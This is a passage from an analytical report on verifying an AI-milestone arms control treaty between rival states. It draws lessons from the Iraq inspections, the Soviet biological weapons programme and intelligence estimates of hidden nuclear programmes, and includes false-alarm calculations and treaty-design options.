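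There are other explanations for Iraq's behaviour. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which also uses the captured records, finds that Iraqi leaders chiefly doubted that compliance would ever end the sanctions. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up his weapons and received not even a piece of bread in return. Iraq therefore admitted only what it thought its accusers already knew, fearing that new admissions would bring more punishment. The study finds that the security explanation fits best later in the decade, especially after 1998. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Iraq was unlikely to get sanctions relief if it revealed more, but could not get it through continued denial either, and that the leadership struggled to control its own officials.

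These accounts are compatible, and each matters for a triggered AI agreement. An American laboratory that refused entry to Chinese inspectors might only be protecting its models and its military customers, but Beijing would find it hard to tell this from hiding a crossing. A Chinese refusal would look much the same to Washington. The sanctions problem could also arise if a late report of a crossing brought open-ended restrictions, because a government that had missed its deadline would then have good reason never to report. A treaty could reduce that problem by setting a lighter penalty for late confessions and stating when the restrictions would end.

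### Why AI is hard to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they compare technologies by two more specific properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets from whatever they see when integration is high.

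Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 armament technologies. Military nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from civilian, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But nuclear technology is isolated, so an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's forces, and states have accepted intrusive inspections. Space technology since 1970 has been hard to distinguish and not isolated. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". They also put cyber weapons,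 drones, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology in it, and find only one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because its military purpose would be hidden in source code and so many other systems will depend on it. This prediction goes beyond their evidence, because their data leave out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and much of AI is arguably of that kind. They say states have had little to gain from limiting such technologies, but that might not be true of AI.

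A triggered agreement also poses a different problem of distinguishability. B needs to tell a laboratory whose staff direct the research from one where AI systems do, rather than military AI from civilian AI. It helps that only a few companies would be relevant, but the evidence lies in how they organise their research, which is among the things they most want to keep secret.

The hardware is more promising because large AI data centres need thousands of chips, a lot of power and elaborate cooling, so outsiders can find them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places them between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. But one data centre may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. Daley also warns that better analysis can make agreement harder. Software that can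 detect a forbidden training run in a stream of records can also reveal a laboratory's schedule, and future software may extract more from stored data. The inspected country would then offer less data, which would leave more doubt and lead the other side to ask for more access.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty instead relied partly on a sensor outside a missile factory, which showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. According to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), thirty American inspectors lived beside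 a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, watching every truck that left.

For AI, the equivalent would be a check that revealed only whether a laboratory had reached the milestone. This would require what Daley calls filterability, meaning that the inspected side can confirm that nothing else leaked out. He regards it as unproven against a hostile state. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body could hold the secrets and announce only the verdict. Both sides would have to trust that body to report cheating and to keep out spies, and UNSCOM's history gives reason to doubt that it could keep out spies.

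### Why an alarm may not justify a response

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state never sees evidence of cheating where there is none. They note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied. False alarms could well be common with AI, since a jump in power use or a hiring freeze at a laboratory has many innocent explanations.

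Suppose that 10 per cent of states have crossed the milestone, and that an alarm is triggered by 60 per cent of those states and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 cases, the 100 crossings produce 60 alarms and the 900 innocent cases produce 90. The chance that an alarm indicates a crossing is therefore 40 per cent, even though a state that has crossed is six times as likely to trigger one as a state that hasn't. The table shows how this figure changes with the assumptions.

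| Change in assumptions | True alarms per 1,000 cases | False alarms per 1,000 cases | Chance that an alarm means a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Detection rises from 60% to 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1% | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| Half of all states have crossed | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| B waits for two independent alarms | 36 | 9 | 80% |

Reducing false alarms raises B's confidence much more than catching more crossings does. A second alarm also raises it a lot, but only if it is independent of the first. Two agencies that rely on the same satellite image have only one piece of evidence. Waiting for the second alarm also takes time, and B would miss 64 of the 100 crossings instead of 40.

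Whether a 40 per cent chance of a crossing justifies a response depends on what B plans to do. If a wrongful response would do as much harm as a justified one would prevent, B should act only when a crossing is more likely than not, so 40 per cent is too low. If ignoring a real crossing would be nine times as bad as accusing an innocent state, B should act whenever the chance of a crossing is above 10 per cent. The same alarm can therefore justify a request for an inspection but not a trade embargo or an attack.

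False alarms would also accumulate. If B checks every quarter and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent per check, an innocent state has a 57 per cent chance of triggering at least one alarm within two years. An agreement that ended at the first alarm would last two and a half years on average even if nobody cheated.

A government has to decide how many doubtful signals to follow up, and there is no scientific way to determine the right number. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground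 tests. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, in which opponents of an agreement could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

### What B could do with proof

As in the Debs–Monteiro model, proof of a crossing deters A only if B acts on it. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), and again in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" He thought that a government planning to cheat would study how to discourage, circumvent or absorb the other side's reaction as carefully as how to avoid discovery. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) returned to the issue.

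Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have held without the agreement. Iklé thought these were a weak deterrent, because a country that cheats gains if it goes undetected and ends up no worse off if it is caught. Punitive measures leave the cheat worse off than if it had never signed. But they require the injured country to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, and Iklé doubted that democracies would keep that up. He also expected little from world opinion, because people forget so quickly.

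If A crossed the milestone in secret, B might be unable to restore the earlier balance after finding out. B could resume its own unrestricted research that day, but it could not erase what A's systems had already discovered. If A had a six-month start and automated research made progress four times as fast as before, A would have gained two years' worth of ordinary progress, and B would be trying to catch a country that was still moving faster. B would need to punish A, for example by cutting off chips or trade, and would need allies to make that work.

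Allies are often reluctant to help punish a violation. Roberts observes that countries rarely do so when the violation doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Governments may also find it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it. American credibility suffered in the 1980s, when Washington failed to convince its friends that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts is less pessimistic than Iklé overall, because treaties have since acquired their own bodies for handling violations. He cites an American negotiator's view that sanctions helped to bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s.

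B might also keep what it knows to itself. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, studied why the United States sometimes concealed other countries' nuclear violations. They found that news of cheating can persuade other states that the rules are weaker than they thought, and can frighten a cheat's neighbours into arming themselves. In declassified documents, they found that American leaders tended to conceal a violation when they thought they couldn't reverse it and that other states would follow. When they thought they could reverse it, they shared the evidence and organised a response.

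A crossing looks like the kind of violation that this theory predicts governments will conceal. A country cannot unlearn how to automate research, and the news might set off a race among countries that had been holding back. B might also worry that its own companies would demand freedom to catch up.

The need to protect its sources gives B another reason to stay silent. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to expose violations but fear revealing how they found out. If B's evidence came from an engineer inside A's laboratory, publishing it could lead to the engineer's imprisonment and leave B without its only source. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson extend the argument to commercially sensitive information, which would matter if a rival company had supplied the tip. They propose an international organisation that can receive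 secret evidence, analyse it and act on it without publishing it. That would help most if the organisation could start an inspection on its own authority.

A would take this reluctance into account. In the base case of the earlier comparison of complying, refusing and hiding, A complied if the chance of discovery was at least 0.50. Suppose B has a 0.60 chance of discovering a crossing but would act on only half of its discoveries. A then faces a 0.30 chance of consequences, and hiding becomes the better choice. Spending more on satellites would change little unless B also became more willing to act on what it found.

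### Four treaty rules that could make hiding harder

Negotiators could make the obligations begin on a fixed date unless each state shows that its laboratories are still below the milestone. A would gain nothing by staying silent or failing to test, and B would not need to expose its sources to prove that A had reached the milestone. Resolution 687, which set the terms for Iraq in 1991, is a precedent. The Arms Control Association notes that it placed the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to declare its programmes in full for inspectors to check.

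Iraq also illustrates the main objection to the rule, because it no longer had the weapons and still couldn't or wouldn't prove it. A laboratory would find it similarly hard to prove that its AI could not do most of the research, since a weak test score might only mean that nobody had tried hard to get a better one. If one country's failure to provide proof activated limits for everyone, a country that was behind could also freeze the leader's work by withholding its own records. The rule would be safer if a missing proof affected only the state that failed to provide it, and led to extra inspections before any freeze. But a government might see little difference between such an agreement and a standing ban, and refuse to sign.

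The treaty could instead base its trigger on inputs such as computing power, which B can estimate from outside. Daley's test case is an American–Chinese agreement under which each side would declare any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual patterns of computing to trigger an inspection automatically. They examined 33 arms control treaties and report that states seldom demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector, so they don't want the system to depend on anyone being willing to accuse.

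This rule is weak because computing power is only a proxy for the milestone, and it becomes a worse one over time. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, after three years a training run just below the limit could achieve what had once required eight times as much computation. A could also divide a run among several companies, or get more out of an existing model by letting it reason for longer, which needs no new training run. Negotiators could lower the limit regularly, but each reduction would catch more harmless work and give each side a new chance to obstruct. An input trigger therefore seems better suited to starting inspections than to starting the main limits, because a false alarm would then cause an unnecessary inspection rather than freeze an industry.

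Obligations could also grow in steps, with reporting at a low level of automation, inspections at a higher one and limits on research only near the top. Coe and Vaynman's model gives this some support. They point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the other side already has many. In the earlier example with λ at 0.3, B needed a detection chance of 0.78. If a step halved A's gain from cheating, from 60 to 30, and the deal kept its value, B would need only 0.14. If the step also halved the deal's value, B would still need 0.71. Small early steps that achieve little would therefore be almost as hard to enforce as a single large step.

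Responding to a doubtful alarm would be easier if the treaty's obligations increased in steps. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access, and a 40 per cent chance of a crossing may well justify closer inspection. But the intermediate steps would be useless if A's laboratories passed through three levels between two quarterly reports. A would also still have the most to gain from hiding that it had reached the final level, which brings the limits on research. Daley warns that discovering a forbidden run after A has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", so the consequences he recommends depend on monitoring during training.

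Finally, a treaty could protect employees who report a crossing that their government or company has hidden. They can explain what a satellite can't see, including whether AI systems or people are running the experiments. The closest example is again Iraq, which for years after the Gulf War concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman report that these came to light only after Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, defected in 1995 following a family dispute. *Sanctions with Inspectors* describes how Iraq then made new admissions about everything it feared he had revealed.

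But the inspectors were lucky that the family quarrelled, and they had already been in Iraq for about four years. Legal protection for employees might make such revelations more common, but it would be weakest under a government that is hiding a milestone, because that government also controls the police and the courts and could treat a call to a foreign inspector as espionage. Employees in an open society would probably talk more freely, so its government might fear that the protection would expose only its own violations. A treaty could partly address this by giving employees a confidential way to report to an international body and a right to settle abroad with their families. Inspectors would still have to check each report, since an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge.

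## The Soviet biological weapons programme as a case of hidden violation

The Soviet Union broke the international ban on biological weapons from the day it took effect in 1975 until the Soviet state collapsed in 1991. Western governments suspected this for about a decade but could prove very little until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The case is relevant to AI because a laboratory that turns microbes into weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, just as a data centre looks the same before and after AI systems take over the research.

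### A ban without inspectors

Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. Britain proposed a treaty against them in July 1969, and that November President Nixon ended the American programme. The British draft banned research on such weapons and provided for inspections. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress that the Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, then settled the final wording with the United States, and that the two governments removed both provisions.

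The result was the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in April 1972. It allows defensive research, which needs the same microbes and much of the same equipment as weapons work. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Article XIII also allows countries to withdraw, as the reference article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes.

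When it ratified the convention in 1975, the Soviet government declared that it had no biological weapons, according to slides on the programme's history from the University of Maryland (2013). But it had been developing them since 1928. Leitenberg also found that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet government signed, so it did not sign in good faith.

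### Biopreparat

Until then, Soviet weapons scientists had bred and selected natural strains. The expanded programme was to use genetic engineering, as Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that the government set up in 1973 and that secretly reported to the 15th Directorate of the military's General Staff. The country already had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs and protein, so Biopreparat had an innocent reason to own big fermenters. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, reports in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that many of its plants did sell medicines and veterinary products.

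Smithson puts the programme's workforce at about 65,000, including 30,000 in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate and 10,000 working on diseases of crops and livestock. These figures rely heavily on Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992. The number of sites is better established. Alibek gives more than 40 in *Biohazard*, and Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 plus a large test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. According to an internal Soviet memorandum, the military had 12 agents ready by 1985. Leitenberg gives 13 by 1990, while Zilinskas lists 15, four of which attack only livestock.

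Leitenberg reports that at least seven or eight plants were ready to start making biological agents if a major war seemed near, and that together they could have made thousands of tons within a year. The CIA and the Pentagon thought that Alibek exaggerated production, though visitors to the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan were later astonished by its capacity, which was about 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year.

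It is less clear how much the new science added to the arsenal. Researchers made anthrax and plague resistant to antibiotics and tried to combine different viruses. Smithson writes that the military turned some of the resistant strains into weapons, but Leitenberg says the stockpiles still held no genetically modified strains in 1990.

Most employees officially knew little of this. The University of Maryland slides describe layers of cover stories. Local people heard that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of its work was civilian. Many employees heard that they were developing defences against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance were officially told that the work was offensive. At Vector, the main virus institute, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance. If the same proportion held everywhere, fewer than 500 of the programme's 65,000 employees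 had it. Many more must have guessed. Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, said in effect that only a child could have failed to see the work's purpose.

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 maintenance workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, failed to replace a filter in a vent. Anthrax spores drifted over the districts downwind and killed at least 68 people, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. The cover story was plausible because anthrax was endemic in the area and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones.

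News reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) at first found too little evidence to blame a weapons plant. After more detailed reports in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. These showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The United States had held this evidence for most of a year, but nobody had known to look for it.

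The CIA now called the case for a leak circumstantial but compelling. It asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence. He was not persuaded, because most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors and an American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Soviet scientists brought autopsy data to meetings in the United States, and Meselson found their explanation completely plausible. The next year he told the Senate that the evidence supported it.

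Meselson changed his mind once he could visit the city, in 1992 and 1993. Tissue samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. His team plotted where the victims had been, and nearly all had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military compound. This did not quite prove a violation, because Meselson estimated that the leak was no larger than a gram, which could have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons specialists thought that it must have involved pounds of anthrax and ridiculed his figure.

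### What Western intelligence suspected

The DIA and other American agencies had some evidence of the programme before Sverdlovsk but misread it. Photographs from 1957 showed what looked like a biological test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island. A 1965 report did not conclude that it was one, Smithson says, partly because the site's test grids were small and looked unlike American ones. In 1969 the CIA believed that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons because their effects were slow and unpredictable. British and American officials also tended to assume that a country with nuclear weapons would not want biological ones.

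In the 1980s the Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of breaking the convention. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) stated flatly that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. In the same sentence, it accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, the "yellow rain" claim that investigators later found to be unsubstantiated. Sceptics who rightly doubted the claim about toxins had less reason to believe the claim about the programme. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, also distrusted the estimates of the time because they "went beyond the evidence too many times".

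The accusation was broadly correct, and Wampler and Blanton note that it understated the problem. But American officials could not prove it, because the Soviet government kept foreigners out of Sverdlovsk and had a defensive explanation for almost anything they might find. American intelligence on the programme was also poor. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who published the standard history in 2012, judged it meagre and often dubious in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

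### Pasechnik's defection and the visits of 1991

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described the whole network, including its work on genetically engineered diseases, and the British told the Americans. Even with this witness, they chose not to accuse the Soviet Union publicly, and President Bush did not raise the issue when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta that December. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested in private. According to the University of Maryland slides, they said they wanted to settle the matter quietly.

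Leitenberg found that Western leaders and officials raised the programme as many as fifteen times over the next fourteen months. They were discreet because they were negotiating with Gorbachev over German unification and large cuts in weapons, and didn't want to weaken him against hardliners at home. Carnegie and Carson's theory that governments conceal violations for fear that others will copy them does not seem to fit this case well, because London and Washington were mainly protecting a relationship they valued more than the convention.

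*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translations of eight Soviet papers from these months, taken from the collection of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict the claim that the country had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day, and two Central Committee staff members complained that its deputy minister had no right to disclose such information.

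The day after the ambassadors' protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and concludes that officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world. In August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze answered the American Secretary of State, James Baker. The Meselson Archive's *Biological weapons* reproduces his talking points in translation. They include the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and an offer of visits to any site that the Americans had named.

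The visits began in January 1991, which gave the laboratories about five months to prepare. Smithson reports that the Politburo had approved visits only to sites that staff had thoroughly cleaned, and that employees memorised cover stories and hid whatever they could move. During these visits and later ones, Western experts still saw chambers for testing explosives and aerosols, buildings hardened against attack, and far more protective containment than the work described to them required. The experts left more suspicious than before, but their hosts still denied everything.

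Alibek defected in 1992 and supplied much more detail. His American debriefers were unsure how to interpret it. One leading scientist dismissed his account of engineered diseases as "sheer fantasy", and officials began to accept it only after a veteran of the old American programme joined the interviews. Alibek was broadly right about the engineering, but not about everything. He later claimed that the Soviet military had decided to load smallpox and plague onto SS-18 missiles aimed at American cities. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that nobody completed or tested such a system. According to the University of Maryland slides, the claim does not appear in his debriefings.

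### Yeltsin's admission and the failed inspections

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk when the anthrax escaped, and later said the KGB had eventually admitted that the military was responsible. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he first answered that nobody had asked him. In early 1992, as president of Russia, he told Bush that the American accusations were true. Leitenberg says the United States forced him to admit it publicly as well. In April he signed a decree committing Russia to the convention.

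Yeltsin's own military resisted. In 1992 Russia sent the other parties a declaration saying that the Soviet programme had never achieved anything of military significance. After further defections, Britain and the United States pressed Russia into a joint statement that September. Russia admitted the violation in the statement and promised access to its military laboratories, in what became known as the trilateral process.

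Western experts saw several civilian sites, but Russian negotiators never let them into the military ones. The statement had made visits reciprocal, and the Russians used this to insist on agreeing every rule and definition before any military visit, arguing that vague rules had led to false accusations in the past. They also used it to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The talks ended in 1996. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the generals responsible but never did.

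Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia again claimed that all the Soviet work had been defensive. In 2025 the American government concluded that Russia was extensively modernising the old facilities. Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence whether or when the offensive programme ended.

### What the documents prove

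The Soviet documents that have become public mostly date from 1986 to 1992. They provide good evidence of the cover-up but very little about why the violation began. Accounts of the 1971 decision depend on former employees, most of whom were too junior to have taken part.

| Question | Soviet documents | Testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Did the leadership know? | The Politburo discussed the programme from November 1986, under the name "special problems" | Gorbachev approved a new five-year weapons plan in 1987, according to Smithson, who relies here on Alibek and others |
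| Did officials knowingly lie abroad? | Zaikov described the programme to Gorbachev in May 1990, and Shevardnadze denied it in August | A deputy foreign minister told Alibek that he knew the official reply was untrue |
| Why did Moscow expand the programme in 1971? | No papers released | Pasechnik described a memorandum that he had heard about but never read |
| Could the weapons reach American cities? | No sign of a finished missile system | Alibek says yes; Leitenberg found no evidence for it |

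Historians also disagree about what the documents prove. Leitenberg says they show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme while denying it. Hoffman is more cautious about the earlier years, and says only that Zaikov's letter shows Gorbachev knew some details by 15 May 1990. On either account, Gorbachev knew of the programme when he denied it to Bush that June.

### Why Moscow signed and cheated

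Soviet leaders could have refused to sign the convention, or signed and later withdrawn, but they may have thought that cheating was safe. There were no inspectors, and Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the secret among six factors behind the decision. The documents from 1986 partly support this. While diplomats were negotiating a chemical weapons treaty that would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites, the Politburo began to plan the destruction of its biological stockpiles within 18 months, which the convention had not led it to do. But the military won repeated extensions into 1990, and advanced research continued throughout. The higher risk of discovery changed what the Soviet Union kept in storage but didn't persuade it to comply.

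A low risk also does not explain why anyone wanted the weapons. Soviet leaders may have wanted them because they thought the United States was cheating too, a belief American agencies had encouraged. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement they had a double agent report that a secret offensive programme continued. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in 1971, and it stopped in the middle of that year, before the Central Committee made its decision.

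Experts disagree about the effect of the deception, and Leitenberg's published views are not quite consistent. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes him and Zilinskas as writing that false beliefs about American anthrax work may have led to the massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme. Two years later he told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. None of the Central Committee papers mentions the deception, and his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists had persuaded him that it made no difference. Soviet intelligence also never found a secret American laboratory.

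The belief that the Americans were doing the same work was certainly useful inside the programme. KGB officers regularly told scientists this but, according to the University of Maryland slides, never presented any evidence. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials knew the truth but did not necessarily pass it down. American openness did little to change this. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

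Scientific ambition is a more convincing explanation. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had little interest in military detail and left such decisions to the Defence Ministry.

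The quotation may be apocryphal, as Zilinskas admits, but nearly all the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential figure. If the programme mainly served the people who ran it, that would also help explain how it grew for twenty years without a clear military purpose. After a decade of research, Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish whom the Soviet Union meant to attack or in what circumstances. The delivery aircraft were medium-range bombers that could reach Europe and China but no part of the continental United States except Alaska. Former scientists suggested that the weapons were meant for China's huge population or for survivors of a nuclear war, but they were guessing.

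The benefits of membership, rather than ambition, best explain why Moscow stayed in the convention. The Soviet Union signed a month before it concluded the SALT I nuclear agreement with the United States, at the start of a period of better relations that brought it trade and technology. Refusing to sign would have put some of those gains at risk. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and continue their military programmes.

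Withdrawing from the treaty would also have made the weapons less useful. Zilinskas argues that their military value lay in surprise, since an enemy that did not know about them would not have prepared vaccines or treatments. Announcing a withdrawal would have warned other countries, and might have led the United States to restart its own programme. The right to withdraw was therefore of little use to a government that wanted to be the only one with the weapons.

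The programme probably grew because scientists and officers were ambitious, and Moscow signed the treaty anyway because membership was valuable. Without inspections, it could sign and still expand the programme. The supposed American programme looks more like a justification for the Soviet one than a cause of it, though that assessment could change if Russia ever opens its papers from 1971.

### How well the comparison with AI works

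In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security agreements for lessons about AI. They treat the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because it relied on self-reporting by states and it took defectors to expose the Soviet violation. They conclude that an AI agreement will need effective verification. The history supports them, but verification can be hard to secure. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed system of checks for the convention, which Wasil and colleagues attribute to concern about companies' proprietary information. AI companies would have the same objection, and a government could use it to cause years of delay, as the Russian negotiators' use of reciprocity suggests.

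A laboratory hiding an AI milestone would be physically fairly similar to the Soviet case, since Stepnogorsk gave no outward sign of the weapons factory inside. In some respects AI would be harder to inspect. The visitors to Soviet sites in 1991 learned most from things the staff could not remove, such as test chambers. A laboratory that automates its research needs no special building to do so, and could switch its AI systems back to ordinary work before inspectors arrived.

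Proof would also have to meet a higher standard. The convention banned all offensive work, so Pasechnik only had to show that it existed. A defector from an AI laboratory would have to show how much of the research AI was doing, which even an honest employee might not know. Experts argued for years about whether grams or pounds of anthrax had escaped at Sverdlovsk, and an argument over percentages might go the same way.

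The Soviet case also gives a rough idea of how long a secret can last. The convention had been in force for about fourteen and a half years when Pasechnik defected. If decisive evidence was equally likely to emerge in any year, the best estimate of that likelihood is about 7 per cent a year, though with only one case, anything from 0.2 to 22 per cent is statistically compatible. Even at 22 per cent a year, the chance of discovery in the first six months would be little more than 10 per cent. In the earlier comparison of complying, refusing and hiding, A hid its crossing whenever the chance of discovery was below 50 per cent. An AI agreement monitored no better than the convention would therefore fail badly. Hidden nuclear programmes provide more cases, and most of them faced better monitoring.

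There are also reasons to expect an AI secret to come out sooner. Soviet weapons scientists lived in closed cities under KGB surveillance and believed that trying to leave could bring extreme consequences. AI researchers in the United States change employers, talk to journalists and sign open letters about the risks of their work. A government could reduce this openness by classifying the research, but it would have to impose secrecy on people used to working without it, whereas Biopreparat was secret from the start.

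A private AI company could hide a milestone from its own government as well as from other countries. Even in the Soviet state programme, generals and officials misled the president, and the Foreign Ministry had to fight for information about the weapons whose existence it was denying. A company that feared a freeze on its work would have a similar reason to mislead its government. The Soviet record also suggests that the models of hiding put too much weight on national gain. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had personal reasons to want the programme, and an AI laboratory's managers would have personal and financial reasons to keep their research going.

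Hiding is less attractive under a treaty triggered by an AI milestone than under a ban like the one on biological weapons. The United States had destroyed its biological weapons, so the Soviet Union could cheat against a rival that had stopped. A state that hid an AI milestone would not get this advantage, because its rival would still be racing to develop AI.

On the other hand, A would have something much more useful to hide. The Soviet Union spent two decades on weapons that it had no clear plan to use and could not deter anyone with, because it denied having them. A could use automated research from the first day to improve its next AI system or design other weapons. It would therefore be more tempted to hide this capability than Moscow was to hide its anthrax, and B would have less time to find out. Pasechnik's warning came fourteen years late, but the delay did the West little visible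 harm because the weapons were still in storage.

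## Hidden nuclear programmes and how often they were found

The Soviet biological weapons programme is only one case, but nuclear weapons provide many more. Dozens of countries have worked on the technology, often in secret, while foreign intelligence agencies recorded estimates of their work. Researchers have since compared those estimates with what the countries were actually doing.

### How often intelligence agencies were wrong

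Alexander Bollfrass studied declassified American, British, West German and East German estimates from the Cold War. He reported on Good Authority, a political science website, that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while the German ones were wrong about half the time. He also found that since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates.

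The political scientist Alexander Montgomery came to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, Montgomery examined American analyses of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that they overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper also covering 16 countries, found overestimates much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. It attributes this mainly to policy, as Montgomery does. He thinks, for example, that American warnings about North Korea grew more ominous as relations worsened.

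Both could be right, because they counted different things. Montgomery gave each country a single verdict and looked only at American agencies, whereas Bollfrass scored separate estimates by several countries' agencies. In a later study of India and Argentina, *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (2021), Bollfrass again found that clear overestimates were a minority. Analysts sometimes overestimated India's programme, partly because they expected India to race China and Pakistan. American and Chinese analysts already believe their countries are in an AI race, so they may make the same mistake.

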